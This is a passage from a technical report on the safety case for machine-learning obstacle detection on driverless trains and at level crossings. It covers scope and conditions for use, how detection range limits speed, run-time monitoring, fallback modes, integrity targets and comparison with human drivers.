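| Exported constraint | Maintainer cleans the lenses every day | Controller allows for a slower train | Operator sends a driver |

Haxthausen and colleagues explain two of these entries. A spot of dirt on a lens could hide an obstacle, and a low sun in line with the rails could saturate the sensor so that it misses a signal lamp. In normal operation, their own design is still meant to work day and night in any weather, provided that certain subsystems are functioning. It relies on combining several kinds of sensor to do this. An applicant making the same claim would need evidence for every kind of weather on the line, so a narrower claim is usually easier to prove.

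The applicant can also narrow the scope by type of movement. *D31.4* (2026), a report from the European rail research programme Europe's Rail, works through the example of a train that runs without a driver between the maintenance centre and the station, and under a driver's supervision in commercial service, when passengers are on board.

For a detector at a level crossing, the scope has to include the speed of approaching trains and the smallest object the detector must find. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that national authorities may set different size thresholds and detection criteria, depending on local risk assessments and operating procedures. A supplier may therefore have to retest the same detector with a smaller object before a railway in another country can use it.

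### Area of use and conditions for use

Vehicle authorisation already has a similar-sounding notion, the area of use, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Area of use of a vehicle* defines as the network or networks, in one or more member states, on which the vehicle is meant to run. Boucault and colleagues explain that this notion today concerns technical compatibility, such as whether the train fits the network's clearances and power supply. They suggest that for systems with machine learning, authorities may have to extend it to also cover speed, light, weather and constraints on users. A train could then leave its area of use when fog came down, even if it stayed on the same line.

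EPSF's suggestion may need less legal change than it seems to, because the authorisation file already contains a second list, the conditions for use of the vehicle, which the applicant identifies under Article 20 of Regulation 2018/545. The European Union Agency for Railways' non-binding *Guidelines for the practical arrangements for the vehicle authorisation process* (2024) give as examples maximum speed, temperature range, and speed limits for when staff have isolated part of the brakes. The last of these already covers a degraded mode. A limit such as "no automatic running when visibility is below 115 metres" would fit well on this list.

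The guidelines ask applicants to write these conditions in technical terms, not as a geographical area such as "the line between A and B". This is restrictive for learned perception, because a builder may have tested its train on one branch line and know only that it works there. To write a condition for use, the builder has to work out which features of that line matter, such as the shortest distance at which the track ahead is visible or the absence of tunnels. Identifying these features also shows which other lines the evidence might apply to.

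Several organisations check the conditions, each in a limited way. The assessment body cross-checks the safety-related conditions against the applicant's risk assessment. The authority checks the whole set in the same way as the rest of the file. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the authority should not check whether the railway company or maintainer has accepted an exported constraint. The applicant is responsible for putting the constraint into the maintenance plan or the operating manual, and may have to negotiate it first. If the safety demonstration assumes clean lenses every morning but the depot only has staff to clean them once a week, the file can pass every check even though the accuracy figure will be wrong in service.

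### How detection range limits speed

A train that must stop short of an obstacle has to detect it from at least its stopping distance:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t.$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $a$ is the deceleration, and $t$ is the time from when the obstacle comes within range until the brakes take effect. The first term is the distance covered while braking, and the second is the distance covered before the brakes take effect. The delay $t$ includes the time needed to capture enough camera frames for the software to confirm a detection, run the computation, and build up braking force.

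The distances below use a 2-second delay and three illustrative decelerations. A real case would use values for the particular train, its load, the gradient and the state of the rails.

| Speed | $a$ = 0.5 m/s² (slippery rails) | $a$ = 0.7 m/s² | $a$ = 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 146 m | 110 m | 84 m |
| 80 km/h | 538 m | 397 m | 291 m |
| 120 km/h | 1,178 m | 860 m | 622 m |

In the middle column, doubling the speed from 40 to 80 km/h multiplies the distance by 3.6. Bad weather such as snow shortens the sensors' range and can also make the rails slippery.

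Solving the formula for speed gives the limit that follows from a detection range $D$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD} - at.$$

*LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) puts the range of lidar at 250 to 500 metres, and *SynRailObs* (2025) cites a lidar method that detects obstacles at up to 500 metres. With $a$ = 0.7 m/s² and $t$ = 2 s, ranges of 250 and 500 metres allow speeds of about 62 and 90 km/h. These speeds are optimistic because they are based on the distance at which the sensor still returns usable data. The applicant needs the distance at which the whole subsystem misses a person no more often than the safety target permits, which is likely to be shorter, especially for a child or someone lying on the track.

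In 2022, Haxthausen and colleagues knew of experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. They therefore restricted their design to freight trains, metros and trams, and considered a convincing safety case for high-speed passenger trains infeasible. The French national railway trials they describe stayed at or below 25 km/h, with a driver supervising. At 25 km/h, the stopping distance is only 48 metres using the middle column's values.

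The line can shorten the range further. On a curve where a cutting hides the track beyond 150 metres, a better sensor does not help, and the same values give a speed limit of about 47 km/h. The applicant can put such limits into the train's map, and conventional software can enforce them.

All this assumes that the train must be able to stop before every obstacle. Human drivers cannot do that today. They run at line speed because the signals show that no other train is ahead, and they often notice a person or a fallen tree too late. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites a study which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. If the applicant claims only to match a driver, a higher speed may be acceptable.

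Braking too late to stop can still reduce harm. Tagiew's *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) gives an example with a car on the track, a deceleration of 1 m/s² and no delay, in which the train avoids the collision if it recognises the car from more than 652 metres, which corresponds to a speed of 130 km/h. Later recognition still lowers the impact speed, and the horn gives people time to get away. With the middle column's values, a train at 80 km/h that detects an obstacle at 300 metres instead of 397 hits it at about 42 km/h. The applicant should therefore state whether the speed limit supports the claim that the train will stop in time or the claim that it will hit fewer obstacles at lower speeds.

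### Keeping the train inside its scope

EPSF requires the applicant's safety demonstration to guarantee that the system does not operate outside its scope of use. But in the same note, EPSF lists as an open question whether anyone can monitor, during operation, that the use of the subsystem is still appropriate.

Some limits on use are much easier to guarantee than others. Conventional train control already supervises speed and position, so a speed limit on a particular stretch needs no new technique. Darkness can be predicted from the time of day. Weather limits are the difficult ones, because fog can fill a valley within minutes while the next station is in sunshine.

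Operating rules are the simplest way to deal with weather. The traffic controller might stop automatic running when fog is forecast, or the operator might send the first train of the morning out with a driver. These rules are easy to write and audit, but they are coarse, they depend on people who have many other things to do, and each one adds another exported constraint.

Independent sensors can measure the condition directly. A visibility meter on the train or beside the line estimates how far light travels through the air, and a light sensor detects glare. Neither needs a learned model, so engineers can justify them with the usual railway methods. Haxthausen and colleagues also expect that a train can often detect when something like a sandstorm blinds all its cameras, because the data from the separate channels deteriorate at almost the same time. But an independent sensor measures only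 what its designers thought of, so a visibility meter will not detect an unusual pattern of shadows under a new footbridge.

Out-of-distribution detection software scores how much each new input differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the engineers, the train treats the perception result as unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews these methods and says that they must detect both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. It also mentions a method for autonomous ships that predicts the vessel's next state and checks whether that state will be unfamiliar. A train could use a similar early warning, since it needs hundreds of metres to slow down.

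An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from whether it is out of scope. A train in a new livery, standing on the next track in bright sunshine, may get a high score although the conditions are well within the scope. A thin haze that halves the range at which the model can find a person may look much like thousands of training images and get a low score. Many of these detectors are themselves learned models, so the applicant would have to prove their miss rate too. The review treats out-of-distribution detection as only one part of run-time monitoring, which should also check that the safety argument remains valid.

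Rules and independent sensors are therefore the better basis for a guarantee in conditions that the applicant has named in the scope, and out-of-distribution detection is most useful as an addition for conditions that nobody listed. An applicant could also use the map to check for reduced visibility. If the subsystem normally recognises a certain signal from 400 metres but today only from 150, visibility has probably dropped, whatever the cause. This is only a rough check, because a lit signal is easier to find than a person in dark clothes.

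### How good the monitor has to be

A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how much the monitor matters. Suppose that conditions are out of scope for a share $q$ = 2% of the time, and that the monitor fails to notice a share $m$ = 5% of those periods. Whenever it does notice, the train stops running automatically. In the unnoticed periods, the model misses half of all obstacles, so $p_{\text{out}}$ = 50%. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the miss probability within the scope. If obstacles are equally common in all conditions, the miss probability during automatic running is

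$$p = \frac{(1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,m\,p_{\text{out}}}{(1-q) + q\,m}.$$

With $p_{\text{in}}$ = 1%, the result is 1.05%, so the monitor's failures have little effect on it. Without a monitor ($m$ = 100%), the result would be about 2%.

With $p_{\text{in}}$ = 0.01%, the result is about 0.06%, six times the figure within the scope. Most of the remaining misses occur in out-of-scope periods that the monitor does not detect, so making the model ten times better within the scope would reduce the total only slightly. To bring the misses in undetected periods down to the level of those within the scope, the monitor would have to detect about 99% of out-of-scope periods. Without a monitor, the miss probability would be about 1%, a hundred times the in-scope figure that the applicant had worked to prove.

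Assuming that obstacles are equally common in and out of scope favours the applicant, because storms bring down trees and also make them hard to detect. If obstacles are five times as frequent in out-of-scope conditions, the 0.06% becomes 0.26%.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If the monitor raises a false alarm 2% of the time when conditions are within the scope, the train spends roughly twice as long in fallback. This makes trains less punctual and also affects safety, because the fallback has its own risks.

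### Slowing down, stopping and handing over

Haxthausen and colleagues divide their operational design domain into four parts: autonomous normal operation, autonomous degraded operation, remote control by a person, and manual control by a driver who boards the train. A locomotive with a driver may also tow the train away. Fixed rules in the conventional control program determine when the train changes from one part of the domain to another. For instance, a train that has slowed down because its position is uncertain can return to normal operation once it passes a balise, a track beacon that transmits an exact location.

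Slowing down is suitable when conditions shorten the detection range but don't eliminate it. With the middle column's values, a range of 100 metres still allows about 38 km/h. However, the train needs a current estimate of its detection range, or it will not slow down enough. Slow trains also keep level-crossing barriers down for longer, and impatient people may walk around them.

Stopping, the traditional safe reaction on a railway, can be the wrong one, as the fire in EPSF's obstacle example shows. A train that stops in a tunnel or on a viaduct is hard to evacuate. If a train without staff stands between stations for long, passengers may force the doors and climb down onto the next track, where other trains are running. The degraded mode should include rules on where the train may stop and when it should continue slowly to a better place.

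Handing over to a remote operator restores human judgement, but the operator often relies on the same sensors. Fog that obscures the camera image for the model also obscures it for an operator who depends on that image. The radio link adds delay, and two more seconds at 40 km/h lengthen the stopping distance by 22 metres. Hunter (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, cites research showing that drivers depend on a mental picture of the present situation, which they keep updating from route knowledge and cues around them. A remote operator who suddenly takes over a stranded train has to build this picture from nothing. Haxthausen and colleagues say that remote control has existed for decades and that engineers can certify it by conventional means. This supports the case for the equipment, but the applicant still has to show that the operator can do the job.

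Staff on board a GoA3 train can look out of the window, but they may be at the far end of the train when something happens, and they lose practice if they drive only a few times a year. On a GoA4 train, passengers have to wait for a driver to arrive. Weather makes this worse, because one fog bank can put every train on a line into fallback within the same quarter of an hour. A control centre staffed for one breakdown at a time would then have trains standing all along the line.

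The rules have to specify exactly how a train reacts when its perception degrades or fails. In one place, Haxthausen and colleagues have a train whose obstacle detection has failed make an emergency stop and change to autonomous degraded operation. In another, they hand such a train over to a remote operator or, if there is none, to a driver. The contradiction does no harm in their thought experiment, but in a real application the first reaction might leave nothing watching the track, whereas the second would have a person watching it. The rules also have to cover the return to normal operation. A train in patchy fog should not return to 80 km/h at the first clear stretch, so the applicant might require the detection range to stay above a minimum for several minutes first.

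Only some of these rules will appear in the authorisation. The European Union Agency for Railways does not expect the conditions for use to include the effect of every possible component failure, although assessing such failures is part of the design. The full list of fallback reactions belongs in the safety demonstration.

### Dividing the scope into small parts

Even a well-defined scope of use can contain conditions in which the model performs badly. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that average performance may hide rare situations in which a function does consistently poorly. Suppose that a model misses half of all obstacles at dusk in the rain but only 0.5% in other conditions. If rainy dusks account for 1% of encounters, its average miss rate is 0.995%. The model would meet a limit of 1%, even though a person on the track at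 a rainy dusk would have an even chance of going undetected.

To find such cases, engineers can divide the scope into micro operational design domains, a concept that Schleiss and colleagues introduced in 2022, according to Thomas and Conrad. Each micro domain is a narrow combination of conditions, such as "straight track, dry, daylight, one adult at 200 to 300 metres". The engineers write a requirement for it, confirm that the training data represent it properly, and test the model on it separately. Dusk in the example would then have its own test result, and the applicant could improve the model there or remove dusk from the scope.

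This division also makes traceability and test coverage easier. Engineers can trace the requirement for each micro domain to a set of images and a set of tests, and can count how many of the domains their tests cover. Thomas and Conrad also propose using explanation techniques to identify the parts of the model that contribute to each requirement. They concede that the division does not improve coverage of the network itself.

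The main objection is the number of combinations. Six factors with four levels each give 4,096 micro domains, and each one needs enough test data to support a figure. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) lists this "state explosion problem" among the criticisms of scoping by operational design domain, and proposes a different model of the railway's operation. Hunter develops that approach and argues that railways, unlike roads, are well structured and repeatable, so engineers can analyse safety route by route. Limiting the analysis to one route removes many combinations; for example, a line without tunnels needs no tests in tunnels. The applicant would still have to translate the result into technical terms for the conditions for use, and revisit the analysis for each new route.

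*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) discusses using micro domains to validate functions step by step. A builder could begin with slow movements around a depot in daylight and add conditions as the evidence grows. Each addition would change the conditions for use, which are among the characteristics that identify an authorised vehicle type, so the builder would have to check each time whether it needs a new authorisation.

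What the train can detect also limits how finely the applicant can divide the scope. Tests can use any condition that an engineer can describe, but the applicant can exclude a condition from automatic running only if the train or its operator can tell when it has begun. For example, a builder might find that its model fails when wet leaves reflect a low sun. If no sensor or rule can identify that situation in service, the builder has to improve the model or exclude a broader condition that the train can detect, such as all running with the sun low over the track.

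## Setting the safety target for the perception function

Once the applicant has fixed the scope of use, it must decide how often the system may miss an obstacle within that scope. Published figures range from one dangerous failure in a billion hours to one miss in every hundred obstacles. They look irreconcilable partly because some are rates per hour and others are rates per obstacle.

### The European design targets

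The common safety method sets two numerical targets for the functions of electronic systems, which EPSF quotes in its 2023 note. The stricter one applies if a failure could plausibly and directly cause a catastrophic accident, meaning one with multiple deaths. If the applicant shows that the function fails at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in a billion hours, it does not have to reduce the risk further. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 1,100 years of continuous running.

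Both targets can apply to the same detector, because a missed rock can derail a full passenger train, while a missed person usually means one death. Taken literally, the targets would require the rate of missed rocks to be one hundredth of the rate of missed people.

Which failures lead "directly" to an accident is also debatable. A detector that has stopped working may stay in service for months without consequences if nothing is on the track. An applicant that counts every such breakdown as a dangerous failure gets a different rate from one that counts only missed obstacles. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) counts missed obstacles, defining the hazard as a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present.

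Under point 2.5.11 of the Regulation's annex, the applicant may use a less strict target if it can demonstrate that this maintains the existing level of safety in the member state. EPSF concludes that non-regression, the French principle of being at least as safe overall as the existing system, is the minimum. An applicant that wants a less strict target on a line where drivers now watch the track therefore has to find out how well the drivers do it.

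In an explicit demonstration, EPSF expects each hazardous situation to stay below its own threshold. This leaves little room for offsetting one risk against another, even though the word "globally" might seem to allow it. For example, a driverless train eliminates certain errors, such as a driver overlooking a signal, but a builder would have little room to use this gain to justify more collisions with obstacles.

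### Integrity levels from 1 to 3

Railway engineers usually express such targets as safety integrity levels (SILs). In the standard EN 50129, SIL 1 corresponds to a tolerable rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 3 corresponds to a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

For obstacle detection on freight trains, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt 10⁻⁷ per hour and SIL 3 from an earlier analysis by Rangra and colleagues. The reasoning is that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train when it hits an obstacle. This is convincing for the people on board, but a person on the track is in the same danger from either train. A derailed freight train can also block the next track as a passenger train approaches.

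The German project ATO-RISK derived targets for driverless trains more systematically. Braband, Kinas and colleagues, who worked on it, describe the method in Oetting and Milius's *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (2023). They listed every function of the automated system and asked how each could fail. They then assigned each failure to a class of accident, took account of any barriers that might still prevent it, and read the required integrity from a matrix in a German pre-standard.

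The team chose a matrix because Germany lacks the data to estimate all the parameters of a fully numerical analysis with enough confidence. Four parameters that are each uncertain by a factor of two can make the result wrong by a factor of sixteen, which is more than one integrity level. To be conservative, the matrix uses an accident that is more severe than average but still credible.

According to Thomas and Conrad, the ATO-RISK project's safety objectives for selected driving functions range from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. Gleirscher and colleagues use the upper limit of that range, SIL 3, as their target. They cite ATO-RISK as confirming this figure, but add that the project describes conditions in which a lower level might be acceptable.

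Crediting barriers is a large part of the method. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, credited barriers for the modules that drive the train in a European research project. For example, if the driving module accelerates too much, the independent train protection system still brakes the train, so the module can have a lower integrity level. Even so, they could not confirm the designers' assumption that the driving module needs only "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. They did not analyse perception, which was left to another part of the project. There are fewer barriers against missing a person than against excessive speed, because no other equipment on an ordinary line checks whether somebody is on the track.

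The ATO-RISK team could take a target from an existing code of practice in one case. The driverless metro in Nuremberg, which opened in 2008, follows a German specification that leads to SIL 1 for detecting people on the track at platforms. The team considers this target transferable to a main-line train entering a station slowly, but requires a separate analysis for a train that passes the platform without stopping.

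The metro specification also defines a test object that the equipment must detect, a ball 30 cm across that weighs 10 kg where weight matters. The equipment doesn't have to detect anything smaller. SIL 1 limits how often the equipment may fail to do what the specification requires. This division works well for a conventional sensor that either detects the ball or has a fault. A learned model has no such clear limit, and may miss one adult in a thousand at 200 metres and one in twenty at 400 metres without any component being faulty. An integrity level for the electronics does not cover these misses, so the applicant needs a target for them as well.

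### Converting between hours and obstacles

The project safe.trAIn set its target as a probability of failure on demand, which Zeller gives as 1%. Zeller's reason is that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The project treats this probability as equivalent to one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{detected obstacles}}{\text{detected obstacles} + \text{missed obstacles}}.$$

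To compare this target with an hourly one, an engineer needs to know how often the train meets an obstacle. If $\lambda$ is the number of demands per hour and $p$ is the probability of a miss on each demand, the hazard rate is

$$h = \lambda\,p.$$

The table shows the miss probability that each hourly target allows, and the hazard rate that follows from a miss probability of 1%.

| How often an obstacle appears | Allowed $p$ at 10⁻⁵ per hour | Allowed $p$ at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Allowed $p$ at 10⁻⁹ per hour | Hazard rate if $p$ = 1% |
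|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Once in 100 hours | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 100% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

With two demands a day, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles does so at more than 8,000 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With one demand in 10,000 hours, its rate is ten times the target, and with one in 100,000 hours it meets the target. Much of the dispute over integrity levels is therefore about how often obstacles appear on the track.

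Gleirscher and colleagues use a figure of two demands a day, counting both obstacles and occasions when fog or a covered lens degrades the sensor data. The figure would be much too high as an estimate of how often a train meets a person or a fallen tree.

The bottom row also shows why an hourly target is not enough on its own. If obstacles are that rare, a train with no detector would meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, avoids this problem by grading rarely needed functions on their probability of failure on demand. On that scale, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

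A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year and meeting one obstacle every 10,000 hours, would meet 50 obstacles a year. With a miss probability of 1%, the fleet would miss one obstacle every two years. A rate of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour would mean one miss every twenty years.

The applicant must define a demand in the same way for $\lambda$ and for $p$. Suppose someone crosses the line 900 metres ahead and is gone long before the train arrives. If the applicant counts such people in $\lambda$, it must also include them when it measures $p$, although failing to detect them would usually do no harm. If it leaves them out of $\lambda$ but keeps them in the test data for $p$, the two figures refer to different events and their product is meaningless.

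The safety target also depends on whom the perception function is meant to protect. The ATO-RISK team did not derive a numerical requirement for detecting trespassers and people attempting suicide, because it accepted the German laws against entering the tracks as a code of practice that covers the risk. It still wants trains to detect such people as well as possible. It requires an explicit risk analysis for children, people with disabilities and people who have slipped down an embankment.

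A camera cannot tell whether a person has a right to be on the track, but counting only those who do can change the safety target. If nine out of ten people on the track are trespassers or suicides, leaving them out divides $\lambda$ by ten and allows a miss probability ten times as high, including for children. Zeller, by contrast, includes trespassers among the people the perception system must detect, and suggests that the public will probably expect this protection. An applicant that follows the ATO-RISK approach should at least state the miss probability it would need if everyone were counted.

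The demand rate depends on the line rather than the train. A fence lowers it, while a new housing estate beside the track may raise it. A target per obstacle is more practical for a supplier because it stays the same on every line. The train builder can then combine this target with the highest demand rate it expects, and state that rate as an assumption of the safety case. If a line turns out to have twice as many obstacles as assumed, its operator can see that the hazard rate has doubled even though the detector still meets its target.

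### The driver as the reference

No earlier machine can serve as the reference system for obstacle detection on open lines. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that the human driver can, because the Regulation asks only for similar functions and interfaces. The paper cites a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. For a different kind of sensor, the applicant has to show in another way that the system is at least as safe as a driver, so the applicant still needs to know how well drivers perform.

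The ATO-RISK team used two expert methods to estimate how often an average driver fails to deal with a clearly recognisable obstacle. The first, which German railways have relied on for decades, gives an error probability of 2 × 10⁻³. Its inventor deliberately overestimated human error, which is prudent when a person serves as a safety barrier. But the overestimate makes the target too lax when the driver is the standard that a machine has to meet, so the team halved the figure to 10⁻³. The second method, from Britain, gives between 2.9 × 10⁻³ and 8.6 × 10⁻³.

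If the driver can't immediately tell whether an object is a relevant obstacle, the British method gives error probabilities of up to 1. The German method's results differ from these by up to a factor of 100. The team trusts the British method more here because the German one mostly leaves out perception errors.

These figures are probabilities per action. Thomas and Conrad give the assumed human error rate as 10⁻³ per hour and write that it would lead to comparatively high safety objectives. The figure is strict only if it means errors per obstacle. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, an error rate of 10⁻³ per obstacle gives 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, which is exactly the SIL 3 target for freight trains. As an hourly hazard rate, 10⁻³ would be very lenient, because even a driver who missed every obstacle would make only 10⁻⁴ errors per hour.

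It is also stricter than safe.trAIn's 1%, although that project describes its aim as "overall as good as driver". The 1% is consistent with that aim if some obstacles are hard to recognise. For example, if drivers miss 0.5% of clear obstacles and half of unclear ones, and one obstacle in twenty is unclear, they miss about 3% overall. A machine that misses 1% overall does better, but it could still do worse than a driver on clear obstacles, such as an adult standing on a straight track at noon.

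Accident data give very different results. Thomas and Conrad cite Lahneche and colleagues (2024) for the finding that drivers can avoid 30% of collisions in good visibility. Tagiew and Balaji report what are evidently the exact figures, from accidents in an unnamed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Drivers could avoid 28.43% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 15.70% to 39.80%), but only 11.81% across all conditions.

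If the applicant took this as its target, it could argue that a driverless train may hit 88% of the obstacles it meets, almost 900 times the error probability of 10⁻³. However, the accident figure measures more than the driver's attention. It also depends on the brakes, the curves and how suddenly the obstacle appeared. Let $u$ be the share of encounters in which the train could not stop in time even if the driver reacted perfectly. Then

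$$P(\text{collision}) = u + (1-u)\,p.$$

With $u$ = 70%, a perfect driver avoids 30% of collisions, one who misses 1% of obstacles avoids 29.7%, and one who misses 10% avoids 27%. All three lie well inside the confidence interval, so the accident data are too imprecise to distinguish between these miss rates.

With the share of avoided collisions as the only target, longer sensor range could also compensate for a dangerously high rate of missed obstacles. If better sensors allowed a train to stop in time in half of all encounters, it could miss 40% of the obstacles in those encounters and still avoid 30% of collisions, just like the driver. The public would hardly accept such a train after it hit a child in plain view without reacting. A comparison with the driver should therefore assess detection range separately from the rate of missed obstacles within that range.

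Tagiew and Balaji collect measurements of how far away drivers can recognise a person. In German field experiments, the median distance was 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night, it was less than 60 metres even with the jacket. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a two-second delay can stop within 240 metres from about 61 km/h, and within 60 metres from about 28 km/h. Matching the driver is therefore a demanding requirement by day but a weak one at night, when laser sensors may detect people whom a driver could not see.

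There are far fewer data on how often drivers miss something. Tagiew and Balaji describe 711 measurements from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. The drivers had to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which appeared about 800 metres ahead on a straight track. The researchers recorded reaction times at 40, 100 and 160 km/h, but did not publish how many cubes the drivers missed. That count would probably understate how often drivers miss something in service, because the drivers in the studies knew that cubes would appear and, on most routes, met between five and eight within about half an hour. A driver in service may go for years without meeting a person on the track.

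Tagiew and Balaji hope that their data will help to turn a German specification, DIN SPEC 91516, into a full standard with targets based on human performance. DIN (2025) published the specification in July 2025 as *Human performance regarding the dynamic driving task for the specification of AI in ATO*. DIN had announced that it would define terms, metrics and measurement methods and provide sample measurements, but had not mentioned a limit value. A temporary consortium writes this kind of specification, so it does not automatically have the wide recognition that a code of practice should have under the common safety method. It can help an applicant measure drivers' performance in a way that others can repeat, but the applicant would still have to justify the target to the assessment body.

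### False alarms and needless braking

The target for missed obstacles needs a limit on false alarms beside it, because a train that never moved would meet that target. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals of a perception system.

A detector typically scores how likely it is that an obstacle is present, and reports one when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The designers can reduce both only by changing something else, for example by training a better model, adding a sensor or waiting for more camera frames, which leaves the train less distance to stop.

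Because real obstacles are rare, even a good detector will mostly trigger needless emergency stops. Suppose each of the fleet's 100 trains makes one needless stop per 1,000 hours of running. The fleet would then make 500 needless stops a year, compared with 50 real obstacles. At ten camera frames per second, this rate is equivalent to one needless stop for every 36 million frames a train processes.

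Now suppose the designers lower the threshold. Misses fall from 1% to 0.5%, but each train makes a needless stop every 100 hours. The fleet avoids one miss every four years but makes 4,500 more needless stops every year, or 18,000 for each miss avoided. If more than one in 18,000 needless stops causes harm as serious as a miss, such as a standing passenger's fatal fall, the more sensitive detector makes the railway less safe. These figures are invented, but an applicant can do the same calculation with its own.

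The European targets limit only dangerous failures, so a perception system could meet them and still brake needlessly so often that it is unusable. Applicants should treat injuries from needless braking as a separate hazard with its own limit. They can also make false alarms less harmful by having the train sound its horn or brake gently while the detected obstacle is still far away, and brake hard only when the distance requires it.

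A perception system can raise a false alarm even when it recognises an object correctly. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a GoA4 demonstrator tested in a mixed-traffic environment under controlled conditions. Its misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes. Most of its false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on platforms, and from trains on adjacent tracks in curves. In those cases, the software had recognised a real person or train but misjudged whether it was in the way. A higher confidence threshold would do little to prevent these alarms, since the software may detect the person with high confidence. The designers would do better to improve the map of the track and the estimate of where the person is standing. Without those improvements, a train that brakes for everyone near the platform edge would have great difficulty entering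 a busy station.

### A target for a level crossing

The same reasoning works for a fixed installation, except that a demand is a closure of the barriers that leaves someone inside. Suppose the barriers at a crossing close six times an hour, once for each train, and one closure in 50,000 leaves someone inside. Then $\lambda$ is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a miss probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,200. If the railway doubles the number of trains, the miss probability must halve to meet the same target.

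A passenger train that hits a heavy lorry may derail, so the applicant may need the stricter target of 10⁻⁹ for lorries and a separate estimate of how often lorries get stuck.

An installation that releases trains automatically, as Odakyu's does, may also withdraw its warning too early. If it does so with probability $r$ after a correct detection, the hazard rate becomes

$$h = \lambda\,\big[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,\big].$$

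If $p$ and $r$ are both 5 × 10⁻⁴, either error alone would meet the limit in the example, but together they give a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds it.

A crossing operates day and night, so 500 crossings accumulate almost 4.4 million hours a year, nearly nine times as many as the fleet of 100 trains. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the crossings would together have a dangerous miss about every two years and the trains about every twenty. The infrastructure manager may find the total for all crossings unacceptable even if each crossing meets the target.

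The existing level of safety varies more between crossings than between drivers. At a foot crossing with no detector, adding even a mediocre one improves safety, provided that people do not start to rely on it and take less care. A learned detector that replaces a conventional one has to be at least as good. The records of the old equipment may be a better reference than any available for train drivers. Germany already has rules for obstacle detection at level crossings, which an applicant there could use as a code of practice.

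False alarms have a wider effect at a crossing than on a train. An oversensitive detector on a train stops only that train and those behind it, whereas a crossing detector that wrongly reports a trapped person stops every approaching train and keeps the barriers down until the report clears. If more people then walk around the barriers, a detector set to miss almost nobody raises the demand rate on which its own safety target depends.

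## Measuring the model's accuracy

The target limits how often the perception subsystem may miss an obstacle or misread a signal, and the applicant has to show that the trained model stays within that limit. EPSF's first requirement is that the applicant be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of the subsystem in a given scope of use. The obstacle detector in the earlier example needs two accuracy levels, one for the risk of collision and one for the risk of fire. Among other questions, EPSF leaves open how many tests are needed to establish each level.

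### Where the errors come from

The three sources of error that EPSF distinguishes (a type of model that cannot follow the true boundary, unrepresentative training data and imperfect training) add up. Let $R(f)$ be the probability that a model $f$ gives a wrong output within the scope of use. The error of the trained model $\hat f$ then splits into

$$R(\hat f) = R(f_{\text{best}}) + \big[R(f_{\text{data}}) - R(f_{\text{best}})\big] + \big[R(\hat f) - R(f_{\text{data}})\big],$$

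where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best model that the chosen architecture allows and $f_{\text{data}}$ is the one that fits the training data most closely. The terms follow the order of the three sources. The first also includes errors that no model could avoid, such as missing a person whom glare has erased from the image. The last can be negative, because a network that fits its training images a little less closely sometimes does better on new ones.

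Nobody can calculate these terms separately, since that would require knowing the true boundary. Developers can still narrow down the source of the errors by comparing results on different sets of images. A network that makes many mistakes on its own training images has an unsuitable architecture or was poorly trained. If it does well on those images but badly on new ones from the same lines, it has probably seen too few examples. If it fails only on a different line, the training data did not represent that line. For the safety demonstration, the applicant needs only the total, which a test on new and representative data measures directly.

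Hardware also causes calculation errors, as it does in all software. Validating on the hardware used in service, as EPSF requires, can reveal these errors. It also shows which reports arrive too late, which tests on a fast laboratory computer would miss. Engineers don't have to repeat every journey, because they can record the sensor data once and replay them into the onboard computer at the original speed.

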